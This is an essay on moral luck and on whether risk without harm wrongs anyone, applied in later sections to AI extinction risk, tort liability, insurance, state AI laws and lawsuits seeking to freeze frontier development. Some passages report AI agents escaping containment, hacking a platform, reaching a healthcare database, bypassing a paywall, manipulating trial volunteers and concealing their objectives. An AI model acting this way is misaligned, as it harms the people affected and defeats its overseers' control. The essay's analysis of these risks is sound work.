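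Neither version implies that the doctor wronged her patient. On both versions, an act must cause harm to be a wrong, but most people would add that the agent must have been at fault, and the doctor wasn't.

### Fortune and Fate

On either version, luck decides whether a careless person has wronged anyone. Waldron (1995), in *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss*, gives the best-known example. Two drivers, Fortune and Fate, pass through a shopping district at about the speed limit, and each turns to look at a shoe sale. Fortune looks back at the road and completes his journey. Fate doesn't notice that the traffic has slowed, and he hits a motorcyclist called Hurt, who will spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair. Hurt sues for $5 million, enough to bankrupt Fate, while Fortune owes nothing.

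Few drivers can feel superior to either man. *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck* (Keating, 2006) cites a 1970 US government report on "good" drivers in Washington, meaning those who had gone five years without an accident. On average, they made at least nine driving errors every five minutes, or more than a hundred an hour.

Philosophers use the term moral luck for the general problem that people's responsibility seems to depend on things they couldn't control. It became a standard topic after Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel wrote about it in the 1970s. It seems unfair that the same glance should ruin one man and have no consequences for the other. *Accident Law for Egalitarians* (Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann 2006) questions the fairness of tort law on similar grounds, drawing on the idea that people should bear the results of their informed choices but not of their luck.

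Defenders of the outcome-only view accept that Fortune and Fate owe different things. Fate owes the $5 million as compensation, not as a fine for looking at shoes, because his carelessness caused Hurt to lose the use of his legs. Fortune's carelessness caused no such loss. If Fortune had to pay half of Hurt's damages so that two equally careless men paid equally, it would be hard to explain why every other driver who had glanced away that morning shouldn't pay a share too.

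Perhaps every driver who takes such a glance should pay for the risk. If one glance in 100,000 causes a $5 million injury, a charge of $50 a glance would cover the cost. Motorists already do something like this when they buy insurance, and a defender of the outcome-only view can support the arrangement because it keeps Fate out of bankruptcy and ensures that Hurt receives his money. But sharing Fate's debt among many drivers doesn't show that Fortune owed Hurt anything.

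Keating would reduce the role of luck by charging accidents to the organized activities that produce them instead of to individuals. A haulage firm whose drivers make a million journeys a year will employ both Fortunes and Fates, and its bill will be fairly close to the expected harm from all their lapses.

Removing luck altogether would be difficult. Goldberg and Zipursky (2007), in *Tort Law and Moral Luck*, point out that a driver may also be lucky or unlucky in how skilled she is, or may hit someone with an unusually fragile skull. Adams (2014), in *No Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, notes that many people find responsibility for outcomes scandalous because luck affects outcomes, but offers a limited defence of it.

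### Whether the two drivers are equally to blame

As Keating makes clear, what Fate owes is a separate matter from how much he is to blame. A defender of the outcome-only view can hold the two men equally blameworthy, because they had the same evidence, took the same chance and showed the same lack of care. The motorcycle that happened to be in front of Fate did not make his character or his choice any worse.

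Ordinary reactions are less even-handed. In Nagel's example, a truck driver has neglected to have his brakes checked. If no emergency arises, he has little to reproach himself with, but if a child runs into the road and the brakes fail, he will blame himself for a death. According to the magazine Nautilus, 90% of people polled about moral luck said luck should never matter morally, but a 2014 study by psychologist Heather Lench and colleagues found that it clearly affected how they judged hypothetical cases.

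One explanation is that a bad outcome is usually some evidence of bad conduct. A driver who hits someone has, on average, been more careless than one who doesn't, and people may keep relying on this pattern even when a story rules it out. Another is that people confuse blame with regret. Fried makes this point about Williams's example of the painter Gauguin, who left his family for his art. If he had failed as an artist, he might have regretted leaving, but that regret would be a response to how things turned out and wouldn't prove that the decision was wrong when he made it. Likewise, Fate has reason to feel terrible about Hurt, to visit him and to apologize, even though he was no less careful than Fortune, who hurt nobody.

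Equal blame doesn't have to mean severe blame. Keating's *Negligent Wrongs* describes the culpability in a momentary lapse of this kind as slight. If so, Fate deserves only slight blame, even though he owes a fortune. Shooter, by contrast, deserves a great deal of blame after a click, because she deserves as much as she would after a shot.

Letting outcomes affect criminal punishment is harder to defend than letting them affect damages. Zipursky notes in *Two Dimensions of Responsibility in Crime, Tort, and Moral Luck* that criminal law has traditionally punished a murderer more than a would-be murderer who behaved identically but missed. Damages compensate for a loss, and a missed shot causes none. But punishment is supposed to reflect how blameworthy someone is, so anyone who blames the two attackers equally has to criticize the difference in sentences or justify it in some other way.

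The foresight version describes the two drivers more naturally. On that version, both should have kept their eyes on the road and are to blame for not doing so, but only Fate wronged anybody. On the hindsight version, Fate acted wrongly and Fortune did not, yet they are equally blameworthy.

### Fried's objection to separating risk from harm

Fried thinks legal philosophers have created a false problem by treating risking and harming as two kinds of conduct. She argues that they are the same conduct, seen ex ante in one case and ex post in the other. When Fate turned his head, he put the people in front of him at risk, and a few seconds later the same turn of the head had broken a man's back.

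This affects what a "duty not to injure" can be. It might be a duty to pay for any injury one causes, which a court can easily apply afterwards. But if it is meant to tell people how to behave, it has to apply before the outcome is known, so it can only concern what is likely to happen. A driver can't follow a rule against acts that will in fact injure someone, because he can't tell which acts those are, and a rule against every act that might injure someone would forbid almost everything. So a usable prohibition on harming has to be a rule about which risks are too great.

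Fried tests this with a vaccine against AIDS that carries a small risk of a fatal reaction. A regulator approves it because the expected benefits are much greater than the expected harm, and in the first year it saves thousands of lives and kills one person. Suppose a court then rules that the company should never have sold the vaccine, because somebody died. The company must now decide whether to keep selling it. The expected benefits and harms haven't changed, so if selling it was wrong last year, it would be wrong next year too, and thousands of people would go without protection. A court that only orders the company to compensate the family doesn't create this problem.

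Judging by results can also lead to deaths. In a footnote, Fried mentions the British decision to check all the railway tracks after an accident. The disruption led commuters to drive instead, and the extra driving very likely killed more people than the checks saved.

Fried's claim that the conduct is the same needs some care. Fortune harmed no one, so his drive can't be described in hindsight as imposing a harm. Only risky acts that end badly are also harmful. Her claim is enough to support her point about rules, since a rule about looking at the road has to apply to both drivers before anyone knows which of them will cause harm, but it doesn't show that Fortune harmed the people he passed.

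Goldberg and Zipursky defended the requirement of actual injury partly as a "buffer zone for free action" that lets people be occasionally careless without being sued. Fried replies that if nobody could judge conduct until harm occurred, the law would permit *all* risky conduct. An inspector would have to wait for a scaffold to collapse before deciding whether it was safe. That would be a strong objection to a general moral theory, but it is a little unfair to Goldberg and Zipursky, whose buffer zone only protects people from private lawsuits. The state can still inspect scaffolds and prosecute dangerous drivers.

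### Whether this gives risk an importance of its own

Fried's argument mostly supports the idea that risk matters as a predictor of harm. She thinks firing a gun at someone's head is wrong mainly because it could have killed him. She rejects explanations based on contempt, arguing that threatening someone with a gun is an especially objectionable way to express contempt only because guns kill people. She also doubts that calling safety a second-order interest, as Perry does, makes any practical difference. On her account, people need rules about risk because they want to avoid injuries and have to act before they know whether one will occur.

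Shooter's act still seems wrong after the click, but that doesn't count against this view. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gave a 90% chance of rain made a sensible choice even if the day stays dry. The choice was sensible because of the forecast, even though the forecast mattered only because it might rain.

Fried's argument does challenge the outcome-only view's claim about wronging. Suppose Shooter owes Target a duty not to shoot her. If Shooter can follow that duty only by following a rule about risk, it seems natural that she also owes it to Target to follow that rule. She breaks the rule when she pulls the trigger, whichever chamber the bullet is in.

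A defender could say that the rule is only a means of keeping the duty, as setting out early is a means of delivering a parcel on time. But a courier who sets out late can still hurry, whereas Shooter can do nothing more to keep her duty to Target once she has pulled the trigger. She has already failed in everything the duty could have required of her, and whether she has breached it now depends on the cylinder. The defender can accept this as another case of moral luck, but must then explain why only an injury, and not the failure itself, gives Target a complaint.

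Fried doesn't try to settle that question. She asks what the state should permit, and she sets aside intentional wrongs and criminal recklessness to focus on useful activities that are bound to hurt someone occasionally. She thinks critics of cost-benefit analysis have not yet offered a workable alternative for these activities. If she is right, any rule of conduct must take risk into account, but risk still matters only because it predicts injuries.

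### What regulators should count

Regulators deal with so many people that expected harm and actual harm are often nearly the same. If ten million people receive a vaccine with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal reaction, about ten will die. Assuming the reactions are independent, the chance that nobody dies is about one in 22,000. Regulators also have a special reason to act early. *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* emphasizes that damages can't repair a death, so the state has to regulate deadly risks directly.

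American agencies, however, have often set their limits based on the risk to the most exposed person or to a typical one. Adler criticized this practice in 2003, arguing that premature death is a loss to the person who dies but a risk in the frequentist sense is not.

In the 2025 book, Adler imagines two possible lives for a woman called Abby. They begin and end on the same dates and differ only in the frequency of death among people in her situation. The higher frequency doesn't affect her experiences, and it doesn't plausibly deprive her of any objective good. She could prefer the life with the lower frequency, but Adler thinks this preference would be so unusual that policymakers can ignore it.

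If frequentist risk isn't a loss, regulators should count the deaths and illnesses they expect to prevent. Doing so can reverse their priorities. Suppose one chemical exposes 50 people to a one-in-10,000 risk of death, and another exposes 200 million people to a one-in-two-million risk. An agency that acts only on individual risks above one in a million would control the first chemical, which is expected to cause 0.005 deaths, and ignore the second, which is expected to cause 100.

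Adler would consider how well people's whole lives go, not just how many people die. If a safety measure reduces the risk of death by one in 1,000 for both a 20-year-old who could otherwise expect 60 more years and an 80-year-old who could expect eight, the younger person gains an expected 0.06 years of life and the older one 0.008. Adler also favours prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people whose lives are going worse. He told Duke Law (2026) that just adding up everyone's well-being ignores how fairly it is distributed. Someone who dies at 20 has usually had much less well-being over their lifetime than someone who dies at 80, so prioritarianism gives a further reason to protect the young.

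None of these calculations counts exposure as a loss in itself, but Adler isn't a strict defender of the outcome-only view. In 2003 he held that risk in the epistemic sense is a setback to welfare. The 2025 book explains how it can be one. A person's belief that she may die can be part of a state of fear, which is bad for her. Someone who knowingly endangers another person out of contempt may also damage her dignity, even if she never finds out. Adler's example is a man who plays Russian roulette behind his victim's back.

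If Shooter felt that sort of contempt, Adler could say that Target suffered a harm, but that harm would depend on Shooter's attitude as well as on the odds. An undetected leak from a well-meaning company involves neither fear nor contempt, so a regulator would count only the illnesses and deaths. If the regulator warned the neighbours, some would be frightened, and it would have to weigh their fear against the illnesses the warning could prevent.

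## What remains of the objection to risky AI development

Some people who build advanced AI systems think there is a real chance that such systems will kill everyone. Suppose a developer trains a new model when the evidence supports a 1% chance that it will cause human extinction, and nothing happens. About 8.2 billion people were in danger, and for those who never hear about it, this was a pure risk. On the outcome-only view, the developer neither harmed nor wronged any of them.

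The developer may still have done something objectionable. A 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people amounts to 82 million expected deaths, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. On the foresight version of the view, the developer should not have trained the model unless the expected benefits were large enough to justify that risk. That holds even if the model turns out to be safe. On the hindsight version, training the model wasn't wrong, but the developer was reckless and deserves as much blame as if everybody had died.

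A good safety record doesn't weaken the objection much either. If the industry takes thirty independent gambles, each with a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. There is about a 74% chance that all thirty will end well, and many people would then think the warnings had been exaggerated.

The record would be only weak evidence of safety. Suppose someone starts out thinking that each gamble is equally likely to carry a 1% risk or no risk. After thirty good results, she should still give the 1% hypothesis a probability of 0.74 ÷ 1.74, or about 43%. If the alternative to no risk had been a 10% risk, its probability would have fallen to about 4%. So survival is good evidence against very large risks but not against a 1% risk, which is still intolerable when everyone's life is at stake. The evidence is even weaker if each new model is more capable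 than the last, because the early gambles may have been safer than the later ones.

### Recent estimates

The 1% figure is only an illustration, and some published estimates are higher. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, the average estimate was 21.5%. Even with practical safety measures in place, the estimates were above 10% for five of the risks and above 5% for all 24.

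The survey used "catastrophe" for something far short of extinction, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. We can't convert the 21.5% into an expected number of deaths, because a financial crash that killed nobody would also count.

Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier tournament in which forecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction this century at roughly 3%. With 8.2 billion people, that is 246 million expected deaths. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports the upper figure as a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", which needn't mean that everyone dies.

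All of these are epistemic probabilities. Saeri and colleagues say their averages summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. We have no record of other civilizations that built advanced AI, so we cannot count how many survived. The estimates can still guide a decision, as the doctor's figures for the two drugs can.

### Harms that have already happened

Some objections to AI development don't depend on forecasts. Saeri and colleagues note that privacy violations, discriminatory outputs and deepfake fraud already harm people every day. Several American states are suing OpenAI over injuries to ChatGPT users. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), Florida accuses the company of giving information to school shooters and guidance on self-harm to young people, and eight other states allege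 that ChatGPT coached users to hurt themselves or others.

There have also been incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists several. In July 2026, hundreds of agents escaped from their protected environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI took days to notice. Other agents gained access to an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and bypassed a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia.

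The outcome-only view can treat the victims of these events like any other victims. Someone who loses her savings to a deepfake has suffered an outcome harm, and if a developer's carelessness caused it, the developer wronged her. But some of the incidents may have had no victims. It is hard to see how reading vote counts without paying made any voter in Georgia worse off.

The healthcare database is a more difficult case. If an agent opened a patient's record, it intruded on her privacy, which can count as a wrong on the outcome-only view because that view excludes only unrealized risks. If the agent could have opened her record but didn't, she is in the same position as Target. Even then, the incident is evidence about future harm, because an escape that hurts nobody still shows that the containment failed and should raise people's estimates of what a more capable system might do.

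The danger of extinction is also not a pure risk for some people, because it has already affected them. AI companies have talked about it so openly that many people know about it and are afraid. A woman who decides not to have children because she expects AI to kill them has suffered a setback to her plans, even if the disaster never comes.

### When the weighing favours the developer

If the developer's new model works as intended, people exposed to the risk without their consent have no grounds to complain about it. The developer doesn't owe them compensation, an apology or even an explanation. This holds even if the developer asked them beforehand and they refused.

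The objection now depends on whether the expected harms outweigh the expected benefits, and they might not. Suppose the model was certain to lead to medicines that would prevent 100 million early deaths. On a simple count, that outweighs the 82 million expected deaths, so the developer should go ahead even if nearly everyone alive would say no.

A defender of the outcome-only view doesn't have to accept the simple count. She could give extra weight to catastrophes, or point out that the developer could also wait. Suppose a five-year delay would lead to ten million deaths because the medicines would arrive later, but would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.1%. Expected deaths from extinction would fall from 82 million to 8.2 million, so waiting would prevent far more expected deaths than it caused.

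Many people think extinction would be so bad partly because it would prevent future generations from existing. But never existing isn't a harm on either of the usual accounts, because it leaves nobody worse off. So someone who thinks risk matters only as a predictor of harm can count only the 8.2 billion deaths, unless she also thinks the end of humanity is bad for reasons other than harm to particular people.

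A developer can also argue that if it stopped, its competitors would build the same thing. This is a serious defence in a comparison of expected harms, because only the difference made by the developer's own choice counts. If the chance of extinction is 1% with this developer and 0.99% without it, continuing adds 820,000 expected deaths rather than 82 million. A developer that makes its rivals more careful might even reduce the number of expected deaths.

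But every competitor can use the same defence, and their rivalry is itself dangerous. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave a 16.6% chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics, meaning the pressure to release powerful systems before others do. The defence also depends on what harm is. On Perry's account, but not Feinberg's, a developer whose system caused a disaster would have harmed the victims even if a rival's system would have caused the same disaster a day later, just as A harmed B in the case of the two fires.

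### The rights-based reply

Someone who accepts McCarthy's Risk Thesis will say that this comparison treats people only as quantities to add up. On this view, each of the 8.2 billion people has a right that the developer not gamble with her life. The developer may infringe that right if enough good comes of it, but each person then has her own complaint, whatever happens later. If death counts as 60 units of harm, each person's burden is 0.01 × 60, or 0.6 units. That is much less than Target's 10, but 8.2 billion people bear it.

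On Smith's account, the probability of a disaster matters less than whether it would need a special explanation. A disaster would need one if several independent safeguards all had to fail before anyone died, and the risk might then be low enough to infringe nobody's right. But if nobody knows how to control the system, its escape might need no more explanation than a revolver going off during Russian roulette. The developer would then infringe everyone's right, even if the probability of extinction was tiny.

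Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, begin with the right to life, which international law already recognizes. They combine it with the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious and irreversible harm. They conclude that states have a duty to regulate AI now, even though experts disagree about how likely extinction is. A defender of the outcome-only view can accept this duty to act before anyone dies, because its purpose is to prevent deaths.

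The defender replies to McCarthy that a right against risk makes little difference to whether the developer should go ahead. To decide whether the benefits are great enough to override the right, we need the same estimates that the outcome-only view uses. Both sides condemn a developer who takes a 1% chance of extinction just to make money. They disagree about what the developer owes if the gamble succeeds. The defender says the developer owes nothing, and doesn't find this shocking when everyone is alive and unhurt.

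A debt to everyone exposed would also be more than any developer could pay. If courts valued a life at $5 million, each person would be owed $50,000 for a 1% risk of death. The total for the world's population would be $410 trillion, more than three times what the world economy produces in a year.

The defender's answer is weaker on the question of who should decide. On the outcome-only view, a developer that has weighed the harms and benefits correctly has no further reason to ask the people it is endangering. Many critics of AI companies object that a few firms are making this decision for everyone. The defender can reply that outsiders should check the firms' work, because firms that profit from going ahead are likely to overrate the benefits and underrate the dangers. That is a good argument for outside control, but the critics' objection would still apply to a developer impartial enough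 not to need checking.

### Why extinction strains a rule triggered by harm

Under the outcome-only view, a lucky developer owes nothing, but an unlucky one can be held liable for all the harm. If the harm is extinction, the unlucky developer would not pay either, because there would be no victim to make a claim, no court to award damages and no company to pay them. McCarthy's guarantee that anyone who suffers harm will receive compensation would be worthless for the same reason.

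Smaller catastrophes raise a similar problem. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. At $5 million a life, the damages would be $5 trillion. A company worth $500 billion could pay only a tenth of that before it went bankrupt, and it would pay nothing more if the system killed a second million. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof.

Insurance would cover only a small part of the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats about $20 billion as a loss that insurers could feasibly cover all or most of. That amount would pay for 4,000 deaths at the same value per death. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack "sufficient capacity" to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

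Anthropic itself once favoured a rule triggered by harm. In 2024 it wrote to California lawmakers about SB 1047, an AI safety bill the governor later vetoed. Weil quotes the company as preferring "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement" and wanting to hold companies responsible for "causing actual catastrophes". He replies that such a rule can't deal with extinction, a danger Amodei had publicly acknowledged.

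These difficulties affect the law more than the moral view, since under the foresight version the gamble is wrong before its result is known. But they do weaken the appeal to tort law, because a court that makes someone wait until she has been hurt before she can sue assumes that she will still be able to.

### Charging for catastrophe in smaller cases

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should make AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. He argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters for which compensation wouldn't be feasible, so ordinary damages can't make developers careful enough.

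He would first make developers strictly liable, meaning liable even if they took reasonable care. The law already holds people strictly liable if they blast with dynamite or keep tigers. In a negligence case, the victim has to identify a reasonable precaution the developer failed to take, and courts don't count refraining from building the system as one.

Weil would then add punitive damages, a sum on top of the victim's compensation, in cases that could easily have gone much worse. In his example, a drug company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. They sue and are compensated for their injuries. But the system has also shown that it will deceive people to reach its goals, and a more cunning one might have waited for a chance to do something far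 worse, so Weil would make the company pay for that danger too.

Suppose that courts expect 1,000 cases like this for every catastrophe costing $5 trillion. Each case should then carry $5 billion in punitive damages, so that by the time a catastrophe was due, developers would have paid its full cost. The method works only if they can afford the payment in each case. If the most that anyone can collect at once is $20 billion, the limits are as follows:

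| Smaller cases expected per catastrophe | Largest catastrophe the damages can reflect | Equivalent in deaths at $5 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $200 billion | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | $20 trillion | 4 million |
| 2.05 million | $41 quadrillion | 8.2 billion |

Weil supplies the figures of 10 and 1,000 himself, and he accepts that the threat of damages would do little about the most extreme risks if there were only ten warnings per catastrophe. On these assumptions, even 1,000 warnings would be far too few in the case of extinction. The damages could still be useful, because a developer might spend much more on safety to avoid a $20 billion bill, even if that is a tiny fraction of the expected harm.

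Nobody knows the real ratio. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund, reports after the July escape described AI companies investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of incidents in which their models had acted without human control. This suggests warnings are common. But many of these incidents may not have injured anyone who could sue, and it is unclear how many involve the kind of failure that could end in extinction.

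Although Weil's proposal makes developers pay for unrealized risk, it is compatible with the outcome-only view. The patient hurt in the trial would receive the extra billions because the threat of paying makes developers careful. The money wouldn't be compensation for her own loss, since everyone else was in the same danger from a rogue system. A defender of the outcome-only view can support the threat as a way of preventing deaths, and might prefer the money to go to the state.

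Weil's proposal faces considerable legal obstacles. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of the proposal, he acknowledges that punitive damages now require malicious or reckless conduct and that no court has based them on injuries that didn't happen. He thinks legislation is a more likely route than persuading judges. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that such awards might violate the constitutional right to due process, that smaller harms correlated with extinction may be hard to find, and that the awards would give developers only a vague idea of what to fix.

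Developers might also learn to prevent the warnings without reducing the danger, for instance through training that only teaches a system to hide its deceptions. To address this, Weil would make the award depend on how far the measures that would have prevented the small harm would also have prevented the large one. That is the right thing to measure, but courts would need evidence that researchers may not have. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models had become better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment, meaning how well they follow human intentions, might decline.

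Other proposals would make developers pay earlier. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* would have the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers premiums based on the risks they create, without waiting for a warning. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) recommends a system like the one for nuclear power, with limited strict liability and compulsory insurance. The system would apply to events that cause catastrophic losses or "easily could have", which is close to Bowen's test for when a risk infringes a right. Weil rejects a cap on liability because he thinks a cap makes sense only if the main aim is to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes.

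Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung give liability a smaller role, as a "gap-filler" until regulators take over. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. His proposal now also relies on insurance. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in February 2026 in which he would combine strict liability and punitive damages with compulsory insurance cover that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. Under this scheme, developers couldn't train or deploy a model they couldn't insure, even if no earlier model had hurt anyone.

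### Rules that apply before anyone is hurt

Some legislatures have already regulated AI risks without waiting for harm to occur. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), the law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

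The outcome-only view can justify these laws in the same way as scaffold inspections, even though a company can break them without injuring anyone. A law that reduced the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.999% would prevent 82,000 expected deaths, and publishing a framework costs very little by comparison. Incident reports also give regulators better evidence for estimating the next risk. The fine goes to the state, so it doesn't have to match any victim's loss.

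The same reasoning can show that a law is too weak. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the New York law covers, which may not be enough to change its behaviour. Someone who believes in a right against risk can also support these laws, so the existence of the laws isn't evidence for either side.

### The attempt to stop development in court

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the nonprofits want a judge to bar these companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had that day. They also want to stop AI systems from independently directing research into more capable ones.

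The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or to people's use of their property. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful, including developing superintelligence and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

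Because the nonprofits are asking for a court order rather than damages, they don't have to wait for a catastrophe, as they would under the damage requirement in negligence. But California allows private parties to sue under this law only if they have lost money or property, so the case depends partly on what the nonprofits themselves have lost. Swenson reports that they say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI.

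Someone who holds the outcome-only view could support the order if the deaths it was likely to prevent outweighed the benefits it would delay. She would also have to consider what developers outside the case would do, since a freeze that only let them catch up might prevent few or no deaths. The nonprofits' own language is closer to a claim of right. They write that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable", an objection that would still apply if the products harmed no one.

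As of November 13, no court had ruled on the suit and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny. Florida made a similar request in September, asking a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and Claims Journal reported that this request was also still pending. The eight other states want a court to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. If the judges refuse all these requests and no catastrophe follows, the outcome-only view implies that the refusals wronged nobody, however large the risk was.
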